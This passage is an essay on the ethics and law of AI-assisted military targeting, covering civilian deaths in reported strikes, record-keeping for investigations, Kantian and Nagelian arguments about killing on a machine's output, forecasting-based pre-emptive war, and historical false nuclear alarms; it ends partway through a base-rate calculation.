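On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to help find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, identified that civilian as al-Rawi.

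A Central Command spokesperson first told the reporters that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the military kept no record of which strikes involved AI, its investigators would have found no indication of AI even if it had been used. The first statement is therefore weak evidence that AI was not used. But Moore was speaking about the operation as a whole, so her remarks do not prove that software selected this car.

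Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not explain how he died, and they say they received no compensation. This falls well short of the committee's standards. The military could have done better simply by recording whether it had used a neural network, which does not require understanding how one works.

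### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) puts the death toll at 165, including 110 schoolgirls, and other reports give higher figures. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports a preliminary finding that American officers set the coordinates using outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to a military base, but the school had been separate from the base since 2016.

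The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. An intelligence analyst had noted that the building was a school, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information. If this is right, the case resembles *McCann*. The strike's planners may have honestly believed that they were attacking a base, but their state already held the information that would have corrected them.

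Nobody has shown publicly that AI contributed to the school strike. American forces were using AI tools in the war, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) finds it unclear how they were used, and how much. Early on, the Pentagon refused to say whether an AI system had suggested the attack, according to Futurism. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, but a program could still have suggested a target that people then failed to check.

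Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may have sped up the use of faulty intelligence and left less opportunity to verify it, rather than producing that intelligence. This is plausible given the reported pace of the campaign. To confirm it, investigators would need to know how the school got onto the target list and how long anyone spent checking it.

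The strike could be unlawful whether a person or software suggested the target, because the duty to verify it applies either way. Lawfare similarly blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. But knowing how the mistake happened would help prevent another such strike. If an officer overlooked one note, the army may need to change how it passes on warnings. If software was drawing targets from old databases, other schools and clinics may still be on its lists.

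### What records would be enough?

An army can reply that investigators do not have to understand a model's inner workings, just as they do not have to explain what goes on in a human informant's brain. A case that reached the European Court supports this. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan relied heavily on an informant when he ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed dozens of people, including civilians. German prosecutors used radio recordings and images from the aircraft to help examine what the informant had reported and how often the colonel had checked. In 2021 the court found their investigation adequate.

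A comparable file on a strike that involved AI would need at least the following:

| What investigators must find out | What the army must keep |
|---|---|
| Whether software contributed | A label on every AI-generated item in the strike file |
| Why the target seemed lawful | The data as it stood that day, the score, the threshold and any other evidence |
| Whether officers took precautions | What each officer saw, for how long, and which checks and alternatives they considered |
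| Whether commanders knew of faults | Test results for that version and reports of earlier errors |
| Whether it could happen again | A frozen copy of the model |

The first of these should not be hard, because Airwars reports that the American agency that runs Project Maven, the military's main programme for finding targets with computer vision, has already created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The file must also name the people who made the decisions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that technical records can show that an AI agent had permission to act without showing who is legally responsible for it.

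Heyns observed that a robot can leave a digital trail, which may allow better scrutiny of a killing than is often possible with soldiers. He suggested fitting autonomous weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was. Footage is harder to recover from a drone that cuts its communications link and destroys itself on impact. Its operators can store the model and its instructions before launch, but they lose the footage unless the drone sends it back.

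Investigators can also rerun a frozen model with one fact changed. If the model uses 300 yes-or-no features, changing each in turn takes only 300 runs. Changing every pair takes another 44,850 runs, which is still feasible. But there are 2^300 possible combinations, too many to test, so investigators may miss a pattern that depends on ten features at once.

How much this matters depends on what else the officers knew. If an intercepted call confirmed that a man with a high score was planning an attack, the call provides the reason the committee asks for. But if the officers had only the score, his family could not learn what the state believed he had done, even from a complete set of logs.

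## Does Kantian ethics forbid killing on a machine's output?

Under Kantian ethics, someone who kills should first have a reason that concerns the person killed, the kind a family would want if they asked why the state killed their son. Several critics of military AI think no machine's output can supply such a reason. Their arguments differ, and some would apply equally to a machine whose workings anyone could understand.

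### The two formulas and killing in war

Kant stated the supreme principle of morality in several versions, which he regarded as the same law in different words. Under the formula of universal law, people must act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the rule a person is really acting on, including the act and its purpose. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he won't keep. His plan works only if he makes an exception of himself, because if everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing.

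The borrower also violates the formula of humanity, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing, because the trick works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

Neither formula forbids all killing. Nobody could will a world in which people kill whoever is in their way, but most people could will one in which people use force against an attacker when nothing else will stop him. A person who defends herself also does not use her attacker merely as a means. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) distinguished between harming someone to profit from his presence and harming him to remove an obstacle he presents. A soldier who shoots an enemy gunner removes an obstacle and gains nothing from the gunner's presence. A commander who bombs a town to frighten its government into surrender needs the townspeople to be there, because he exploits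 their deaths.

Kant accepted that a wronged state could go to war, since no court stood above states to settle their disputes, though he thought states had a duty to leave this condition. But in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he called for the eventual abolition of standing armies, partly because he thought paying men to kill or be killed used them as mere machines. An army that sends drones instead of soldiers avoids that objection, at least on its own side.

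### Acting for reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. First, they argue that a machine can't exercise moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to a set of rules. Second, they object that a machine kills for no reason at all, even if it always picks the right target. To act for a reason, a person has to take some fact as counting in favour of what she does, for instance by believing that it does, and a machine has no beliefs or attitudes of this kind.

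Purves and colleagues support this with two examples of human soldiers. In the first, a racist who longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group enlists when his country fights a just war against soldiers from that group, and he kills only lawful targets. In the second, a sociopath obeys every rule of war but is indifferent to the lives he takes. Both do what a good soldier would do, yet most people find their killings disturbing and would object to a government that recruited such men on purpose. Purves and colleagues think that sending large numbers of autonomous weapons to war resembles that recruitment policy.

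Kant himself treats bad motives more leniently. He describes a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper's action has no moral worth, but he has not cheated anyone. If lawful killing is like giving the right change, a bad or missing motive does not make it impermissible. Purves and colleagues must therefore also claim that a soldier acts rightly only if he has the right intention. Just war theory traditionally requires governments that start a war to have a right intention, but philosophers dispute whether each killing requires one.

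An enemy who faces a machine loses the chance of mercy. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot a soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed the shot, but Orwell saw the man more as a fellow creature than as an enemy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people who feel compassion can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. Wood and Rebera similarly warn that a targeting system may correctly identify someone soldiers are allowed to attack but miss facts that raise doubts about whether they should. Human soldiers can also be cruel, however, so an enemy might still reasonably prefer to face the machine.

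Wood and Rebera also hold that machines only execute processes and never decide anything. If they are right, a drone no more has reasons than an avalanche does, and the commander who launches it is the one who acts, for reasons of her own. Purves and colleagues would reply that she has not chosen this particular target. They accept the awkward consequence that their objection would apply to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, because it would select its victims without having reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They avoid recommending the ordinary mine by allowing that saving enough civilian lives could outweigh their objection. That is sensible, but it gives up on a Kantian prohibition that holds however many lives breaking it would save.

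This argument does not depend on opacity, because a radar-guided gun that follows a rule anyone can read has no more reasons than a neural network does. Opacity does affect the reply that the commander's reasons are enough. If she launches a drone to destroy enemy tanks and its network attacks a bus because the bus is muddy, her reason does not explain the death, and neither does anyone else's. But if thorough tests show that the drone reliably attacks tanks and spares other vehicles, her reason does explain what it hits, even though nobody can read the network.

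### What one could say to the person killed

A commander can have a reason for killing someone but be unable to justify the killing to that person. In *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, Nagel uses this idea to explain why some acts of war are wrong whatever good they do. He defends absolutism, the view that a person must never commit murder, even to prevent several other murders.

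Nagel argues that hostility, even in an ordinary quarrel, must be directed at the person who provokes it and at whatever about him provokes it. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he may not mock the driver's accent or let the air out of his tyres. In war, a soldier may machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at him, but he may not shoot the man's wife and children to distract him, even if that would let him capture the man alive. The principle also distinguishes people who supply an army with weapons from farmers who feed it, because soldiers need food as human beings, not as fighters.

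Nagel thinks this shows how a soldier can kill an enemy and still treat him as a person. The soldier could say to him, "It's either you or me," but Nagel thinks nobody could say to the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total benefits and harms, might say exactly that. Nagel answers that this would be a justification to the world at large, which the victims are expected to appreciate. When nothing about the victim justifies the attack, he writes, it becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation".

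Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), applies this to autonomous weapons. When such a weapon selects a target, it seems that nobody has decided whether that person should live or die, so the relation between killer and victim is missing. Sparrow raises an objection to his own argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there. Someone who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill, because who will step on it is not yet determined. If these two can still respect the people they kill, so can an officer who launches a robot.

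Sparrow therefore falls back on shared attitudes. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong, even though it causes him no suffering, because people understand it as contempt. What counts as contempt can vary between societies and over time. Sparrow cites a survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill, and takes it to mean people see such a killing as treating the victim like vermin. He admits this is a weaker case than many critics want, but thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. But the attitudes could change as the weapons become familiar, and some of the people surveyed may have feared malfunctions, which is a worry about safety rather than respect.

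Jenkins and Purves, two of the philosophers who argued that machines lack reasons, replied to Sparrow in the same journal, in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They think that if an army may send soldiers into a town, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians there is consistent with respect. Sparrow had already answered a related argument, that the residents might prefer machines. He said that people who must choose between being threatened by robots and being threatened by badly trained 19-year-olds have not freely consented to either. He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack. But Jenkins and Purves assume that the attack is already justified. The preference then bears only on how to carry it out, and ignoring it would be hard to reconcile with respect for the residents.

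Nagel's question about what one could say to the victim is more useful than the search for a human relation, because it separates systems that Sparrow treats alike. If an opaque network has recognised a tank, the commander could tell its driver, "You were driving a tank towards us." That is a true statement about him, and it is enough however the network recognised the tank. If an opaque program has picked a man out of phone records and nobody has investigated him, the commander could tell him only that a program which is usually right had put him on a list. That explains why the army trusts the program, but it is a justification to the world at large rather than to him.

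Making the program readable would not necessarily give an officer a reason for the killing that she could offer the target. If it showed that he changes phones often and has a cousin who fights, he could fairly answer that neither is an attack on anyone. If she had evidence that he planted bombs, she could give him that as a reason, and it would hardly matter how his name had come up. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has made a decision, but he knows almost nothing about the man that could serve as a reason. A human decision to act on the software's output is therefore not enough to preserve respect for the target, contrary to what The Strategy Bridge suggests.

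Nagel was unsure how far his principle reached. He could not fully explain why soldiers may try to kill their attackers instead of merely stopping them. He also suggested that modern war might be too impersonal to satisfy the principle at all, which would lead in practice to pacifism. A critic who uses Nagel against drones has to explain why the same argument does not condemn long-range artillery.

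### Dignity and data

Many campaigners object on grounds of dignity. Kant held that a person has dignity rather than a price, and so cannot be exchanged for an equivalent. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes how several writers apply this idea. Heyns holds that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He adds that people lose some of their own dignity when machines kill in their name, because they have given up a moral decision that was theirs. Asaro argues that taking a life requires informed and considered human judgement, even if a machine could follow the law of war perfectly. Ulgen, who draws directly on Kant, objects that the weapons treat people as disposable things and expose only one side to danger.

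Most of these complaints fit older weapons too. People killed by a shell have no chance to appeal to anyone, and a bomber flying above the range of enemy guns puts only the people below in danger. Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey regards as the main critic of the dignity argument, thinks dignity protects individuals through a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated and the right to a minimum quality of life. He denies that death by machine is in itself demeaning. He thinks the dread of living under such weapons could violate civilians' dignity, but he accepts that missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Opacity may add to it, since he lists the weapons' inscrutability among the things that make people afraid.

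Sharkey agrees with the campaigners that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but she does not think the case against them should rely on it, because other weapons are against dignity too and the word has several meanings. It can mean a worth that nobody can lose or a standing that humiliation can take away, so concentration camp guards rob a prisoner of dignity only in the second sense. Sharkey recommends combining dignity with other objections. She finds the technical ones most convincing, chiefly that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. This makes her case easier to test, but progress in AI could weaken it. However, she sees no good reason to expect that machines will come to understand what is morally acceptable.

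Leonard Kahn, in a chapter of *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), tries to specify what respect for dignity requires. On his account, an action in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. A weapon meets the standard if it behaves as a responsible soldier would. Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can do this. An army could test a weapon against his standard, but the standard makes respecting dignity almost the same as obeying the law of war. Heyns and Asaro, who object even to machines that obey the law, would say he has left out what they care about.

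The comparison with artillery also overlooks how much the attacker can find out about the target. A gun crew firing at a trench cannot find out who is in it, but an officer with a target list has a man's name, address and phone records, and often has days to study them. If he approves the strike without opening the file, he treats the man's life as not worth an hour's work. This is disrespectful in a way that firing at a trench is not, and it would be equally disrespectful if the list came from a readable program or a card index. The objection also applies to software that only recommends targets, which campaigners overlook if they worry only about weapons that fire by themselves.

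### What systematic killing does to the killers

Approving names all day may also harm an officer morally. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the idea that methodical killing is morally better than killing in anger. Drawing on the history of systematic killing, they argue that it encourages people to devalue their victims and weakens the killers' own capacity to act as moral agents. They expect autonomous weapons to have the same effects, sometimes more severely.

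Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought people owe animals nothing directly, but that cruelty to animals dulls the compassion people need in dealing with one another. A Kantian could likewise object to a way of killing even if every victim was a lawful target, because it makes officers less able to notice when someone is not.

This is partly a claim about psychology, and the evidence from Gaza is ambiguous. The officer who praised Lavender because it "did it coldly" sounds like someone Renic and Schwarz might describe, but he was also working amid grief and pressure from his superiors. An army could look for the effect by having officers assess files on people whose status it already knows, at the start of their posting and again six months later. If they identify fewer of the civilians the second time, the work may have dulled their judgement, though tiredness could also explain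 it.

Killing without machines also damages the people who do it. Robillard and Strawser argue that a society can exploit its soldiers by leaving them to make terrible moral choices it has not prepared them for. A fully autonomous weapon would spare some soldiers those choices. Software that recommends targets may force more of them, since it can present one officer with more people to kill in a week than he would otherwise have faced in a career.

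Renic and Schwarz's argument does not depend on opacity, because the organisers of past massacres worked from lists that anyone could read. But opacity hides the grounds for choosing a target, and an officer might stop if he could see that the stated ground was absurd, such as a baker's daily trips to the depot.

### Trust between enemies

Kant also objected to some ways of killing in war because they endanger the peace that has to follow. In the sixth preliminary article of his essay on perpetual peace, he forbids hostilities that would "make mutual confidence in the subsequent peace impossible", such as using assassins and poisoners or breaking the terms of a surrender. He thought enemies must keep some trust in each other's character even while they fight, because otherwise they could never make peace and the war would become one of extermination. The American philosopher John Rawls made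 a related point in a Dissent magazine essay on the bombing of Hiroshima, holding that a decent democratic society fights a just war for the sake of a just and lasting peace.

In section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant repeats the point about trust and adds that a state may defend itself by any means except those that would make its own subjects unfit to be citizens. He rules out employing them as spies, assassins or poisoners, or to spread false reports, and suggests that snipers who lie in wait for individuals belong with the assassins. His remark about citizens is close to Renic and Schwarz's concern, since he condemns a method for what it does to the people who use it.

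Few people now accept this whole list, and every large army trains snipers. The concern for trust is easier to apply. A drone that hunts tanks at the front gives people little reason to doubt a later peace. Tank crews know why they are targets and that the danger will end when they leave their tanks. Bombing suspects in their family homes is closer to what Kant feared, because it singles out individuals and attacks them when they are not fighting.

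Opacity makes this worse. A ceasefire holds only if fighters believe they will be safe once they stop fighting. If nobody knows what raises a man's score, he can't know that going home will lower it, and the officers on the other side can't honestly promise him that it will. They can promise to switch the program off, but he would have to trust them to do it.

Still, Kant's article forbids only acts that make trust impossible, and states have come to trust each other again after very destructive attacks. The United States burned Japanese cities in 1945 and was Japan's ally within seven years. The article gives an army good reason to think about how its targeting will look to the people it must later make peace with, but it would be hard to derive a ban on opaque software from it.

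### Could an army announce its policy?

In an appendix to the same essay, Kant proposes a test for any action that affects other people's rights. The action is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. If someone could not admit what he is doing without provoking everyone to resist him, he must be threatening them all. One of Kant's examples is a state that makes promises to other states while reserving the right to break them whenever its welfare requires. If it said so openly, the others would avoid it or unite against it. The test applies to the maxim, not to every detail, so an army can admit that it ambushes enemy soldiers but keep the time and place secret.

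A policy of killing on grounds that nobody can state does not obviously fail this test, because the users of an opaque program are not hiding grounds that they know. An army could announce that it attacks people whom a program identifies as fighters, that nobody can say why the program picks a particular person, and that about one in ten of them is not a fighter. The announcement would do little to help fighters escape. If the army published the weights of a readable program, fighters could study them and change their habits, so an army may find it easier to be open about an opaque program than about a readable one.

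But Kant did not think that passing the test makes a policy just. He pointed out that someone with overwhelming power does not need to conceal his maxims, because nobody can stop him. A strong army could announce its error rate and carry on killing at the same rate. Publishing the policy would show only that the policy did not depend on concealment.

The announcement would also be of little use to the people living under it. In the invented territory where a program wrongly flagged 2 per cent of civilians, a civilian who read the published figures would learn that she had a 1 in 50 chance of being flagged, but not how to avoid it. If the army instead announced that it attacks people who carry weapons to the front, she could protect herself by not carrying any. Kant thought that people are free when they live under common laws that limit everyone's freedom equally, and nobody can live under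 a law without knowing what it requires. An opaque ground for killing fails this stricter demand, and so does one the army understands but keeps secret. A published, readable program also fails it if it flags people partly for having a cousin among the fighters, since she can't change her family.

Under the formula of universal law, the army must also be able to accept its enemies adopting the same policy. Whether it could depends on how the policy is described. Any army could will that everyone use the most accurate means available to identify enemy fighters, but few could will that everyone save time by killing people in their homes based on an unexamined score. Critics have long complained that the same action can pass or fail the formula depending on the wording. Kantians can reply that the maxim must be the one on which the person really acts. If officers had time to check and chose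 not to, saving time was part of their maxim and must be included in any honest description of it.

An army could meet both demands and still use an opaque program to decide whom to investigate. It would announce that it attacks only people who take part in the fighting, and it would attack a suspect only after someone had found evidence that he did. Why the program flagged him would then matter about as much as why a detective first opened a file. The army doesn't need to investigate each target of a drone that hunts tanks, because it can announce that it attacks tanks and test whether the drone does so. But if the army's only evidence against a person is the program's score, it can announce only that it kills people with high scores, and people who hear this won't know what to stop doing to avoid being attacked.

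## Can a machine's warning justify striking first or launching nuclear weapons?

Targeting software predicts whether a person is a fighter. Governments also want to predict whether another state is about to attack, and acting on a wrong prediction could start a war. When the attack might be nuclear, a leader may have only a few minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

### How close must an attack be?

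The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The best-known statement of what it may do before an attack comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed it in December 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

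Webster's formula requires both imminence, meaning that the attack is about to happen, and necessity, meaning that nothing short of force would stop it. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats imminence mainly as evidence of necessity, because there is no time to negotiate when an attack is an hour away but there usually is when it is a year away. He finds no legal basis for striking a state that might attack one day, and notes that lawyers still dispute whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid (Lieber Institute, *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*).

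Some governments and lawyers want a looser test. Britain weighs a list of factors, including how immediate the threat is and whether there will be a later chance to act with less harm. A critic quoted by Just Security finds it unclear how much weight each factor carries, and a programmer who put the list into software would have to invent the weights.

Walzer also thought Webster's formula too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he permits a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which requires an obvious intention to do harm, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, sent away the UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Walzer defends the strike even though he thinks President Nasser would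 probably have been pleased to keep these gains without a war. His test therefore requires hostile acts that anyone can see, but not proof that the enemy has decided to attack.

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban argues that a rule permitting war against more distant threats would cause too many wars if every state followed it. Any two rivals arming against each other might both have grounds to attack, and their governments would often misjudge the danger because the evidence would be speculative. Luban makes an exception for "rogue states", which have a violent record, a militaristic ideology and a growing capacity to do harm. He defends this exception partly by treating imminence as a matter of probability rather than time. On that reading, an accurate enough forecast could make a distant attack count as imminent.

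Kant's publicity test, under which a policy is wrong if announcing it would defeat it, supports Luban's general rule. Kant argued that if smaller states announced that they would attack a neighbour merely because it had grown powerful, the neighbour would attack them first. (Two years later, in the *Doctrine of Right*, he was more permissive, accepting another state's preparations for war as grounds for attacking it.) A government that promised to attack any state its software rated above 80 per cent would likewise give its rivals a reason to strike before their ratings rose.

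### What a forecast of war leaves out

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expect governments to use machine learning to estimate whether another state's preparations will end in an attack. A program could also compare the harm from striking needlessly with the harm from waiting too long. Doctors routinely make such comparisons, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders do so as thoroughly before a war. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board suggested in 2016 that software might soon find useful clues to future events in very large datasets. Deeks and colleagues also cite researchers who used machine learning to detect changes in authoritarian states' news coverage before armed conflicts.

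These programs find correlations, but the same visible preparations can precede different decisions. In the summer of 1990 Iraq massed troops near Kuwait and then invaded. In October 1994 it moved troops towards the border again, then withdrew them. Deeks and colleagues mention Iraq's movements in the 1990s as an example of brinkmanship, in which a state prepares for war to frighten a rival without planning to fight. Satellite images can show tanks near a border, but whether the tanks will cross it may depend on a cabinet debate that has not happened yet.

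Suppose a program gives a neighbouring state an 80 per cent chance of attacking within a year. If the figure is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 states in similar situations would attack. But the government cannot tell from the figure whether this neighbour's leader has decided to attack. It still has time to change the outcome, as police do when software flags a man as likely to commit a shooting. It can threaten sanctions, ask allies to send troops, or offer the leader a way to back down.

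Roscini considers a program that predicts, from a head of state's erratic behaviour and military strength, that he will attack sooner or later. Some writers argue that if the attack is inevitable, removing him early would save lives. Roscini replies that they mistake probability for certainty, since world politics has far more variables than a game of chess. Even if the attack were certain unless somebody prevented it, the threatened state would have to show that only force could prevent it, which is harder when the attack is further off.

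A forecast can also change the thing it predicts. If the government responds to the 80 per cent figure by mobilising its army, the neighbour's software may detect the mobilisation and raise its own estimate. Two accurate programs could then help cause a war that neither government wanted. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) warns of a similar spiral, the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

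Forecasts are still useful. An 80 per cent chance of invasion gives a government an excellent reason to call the neighbour's leader, move civilians away from the border and prepare defences. These measures kill no one, and the government can reverse them if the forecast is wrong.

### If the attack was never coming

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq and was expecting a counter-attack. Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a hostile missile. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) discusses whether a state's responsibility for such a mistake should depend on an objective standard or on what the state believed.

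In a 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it first. It also called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which leaves a government little room to rely on its sincere belief. In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights was more lenient towards soldiers who honestly believed they faced a bomb, but it still found against the state that had misinformed them.

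A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but reduces or removes the blame. Suppose one state bombs another's airfields because its software wrongly reports an attack. It is more plausible to treat this honest mistake as an excuse at most. If the mistake made the bombing lawful, it would be hard to explain why the other state's pilots could shoot back, yet they have done nothing to lose their right to self-defence. The legal scholar Vidmar asks whether international law has room for excuses at all, because no court has compulsory jurisdiction to examine them case by case.

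RMLNLU Law Review proposes strict liability, which would make states responsible for their mistakes even when they were reasonable. This would give governments a strong reason to check their warnings and would help the families of people killed on an airliner shot down by mistake. It would achieve much less after a mistaken nuclear launch, when there might be no functioning government to pay or receive compensation. Amoroso and colleagues observe that lawyers have discussed mistaken self-defence mostly in connection with cyberattacks, although mistakes in nuclear warning would be far worse.

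If a reasonable mistake does excuse a state, a mistake based on an opaque program's output could be reasonable, because people can reasonably hold beliefs whose grounds they can't inspect. A pilot in thick cloud trusts her altimeter, even if she has no idea how it works, because such instruments have a long record of being right. An opaque program that detects rocket launches could earn similar trust. A program that forecasts invasions has no comparable record, so a government that relies on it needs to examine the evidence behind each forecast. Opacity is therefore most harmful when testing can't establish that a system is reliable.

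Roscini, like Deeks and colleagues, thinks it is not enough for a program to report a 90 per cent chance of attack. Deeks and colleagues want it to show the evidence for its estimate, such as growing stocks of weapons, the rival's past behaviour and images of troop movements. Leaders could then notice what is missing and add what they know from other sources, for example that the rival had announced an exercise.

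They would also have a better chance of detecting a trick. Deeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could send a cyberattack through a third country's computers and add forged messages and fake online chatter, so that the victim's software blames the third country. If the victim retaliates against that country, the attacker has started a war between two of its rivals. Officials who can see that the estimate depends on a few messages, rather than seeing only the number, would know to check those messages.

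Better software could also make mistakes harder to excuse. Roscini points out that a state must judge on the information reasonably available to it, and AI may make more information available. A government that had a good program but attacked without consulting it might be unable to defend its mistake as reasonable.

### Nuclear warning in under 30 minutes

Nuclear early-warning systems usually look for missiles that are already flying. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick the missiles up several minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. Officers compare the satellite and radar data, decide whether the attack is real and inform the country's leader. The officers and the leader have less than 30 minutes before the missiles land, or about half that if a submarine fired them from near the coast.

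Some states keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles before the incoming ones land. They want it mainly because missiles in underground silos are easy to target and might be destroyed in the attack. In a 2022 policy review, the United States kept the option but said the country did not rely on it. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable information about a missile attack on Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

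If the missiles really are on their way, imminence is no longer in doubt. Roscini regards it as uncontroversial that a state may defend itself against an attack that has begun but has not yet done damage. Necessity is harder to establish, because launching its own missiles does not stop those already in the air. It lets the state use its silo missiles before they are destroyed, and it may destroy enemy missiles that have not yet been fired. A state with missiles on submarines at sea could wait for the first explosion and still strike back.

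The two possible errors also have very unequal consequences. If leaders dismiss a genuine warning, they may lose their silo missiles and some of their options, but the incoming warheads would have landed whatever they decided. If they believe a false warning and launch, they start a nuclear war.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers at NORAD then checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. Test data had entered the live warning system, and the computer had displayed it as a real attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the incident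 in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

Robert Gates, later the secretary of defence, recalled in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser received a call one night reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The adviser was about to telephone the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. Historians are unsure whether this happened in November 1979 or the following June, during a similar alarm that engineers traced to a faulty computer chip.

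The best-known Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably set off the alarm.

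Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He did not fully trust the new satellite system, and operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, though it was too early for them to do so. He also thought that if the United States started a nuclear war, it would fire far more than five missiles. He later described his decision as roughly a fifty-fifty guess.

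It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. His job was to assess and report warnings, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. That claim is reassuring, but Russia had an interest in people believing it.

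Ahmed (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Warfare and Towards Laws*, concludes from the episode that even highly accurate software cannot replace human judgement. One case can't establish this. Programmers who thought of it in advance could easily write a rule that treats a report of only five missiles as suspicious. But that rule could be disastrous if an enemy began with a small strike to kill the country's leaders. Petrov contributed an opinion about how Americans would behave, and he might have been wrong.

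Roscini gives another example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American depth charges were exploding near a Soviet submarine, and its commander wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer refused to consent because he was not convinced that a war had started. Roscini wonders whether AI would have been so cautious. But the commander who wanted to fire was also human, so the submarine's safety depended on a rule that gave someone else a veto.

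None of these warning systems was an opaque neural network. The 1979 false alarm came from ordinary software displaying test data, and officers found the error because they could compare the display with the original signals. A program that turned those signals directly into a warning could make this check much harder unless it also saved the signals.

### How far should leaders believe an alarm?

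The numbers in this example are invented. On an ordinary day, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000,000. The warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. If the system ran for 10 million ordinary days, it would face about 10 attacks and detect nearly all of them, and it would also give about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore

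0.999 × 0.000001 / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

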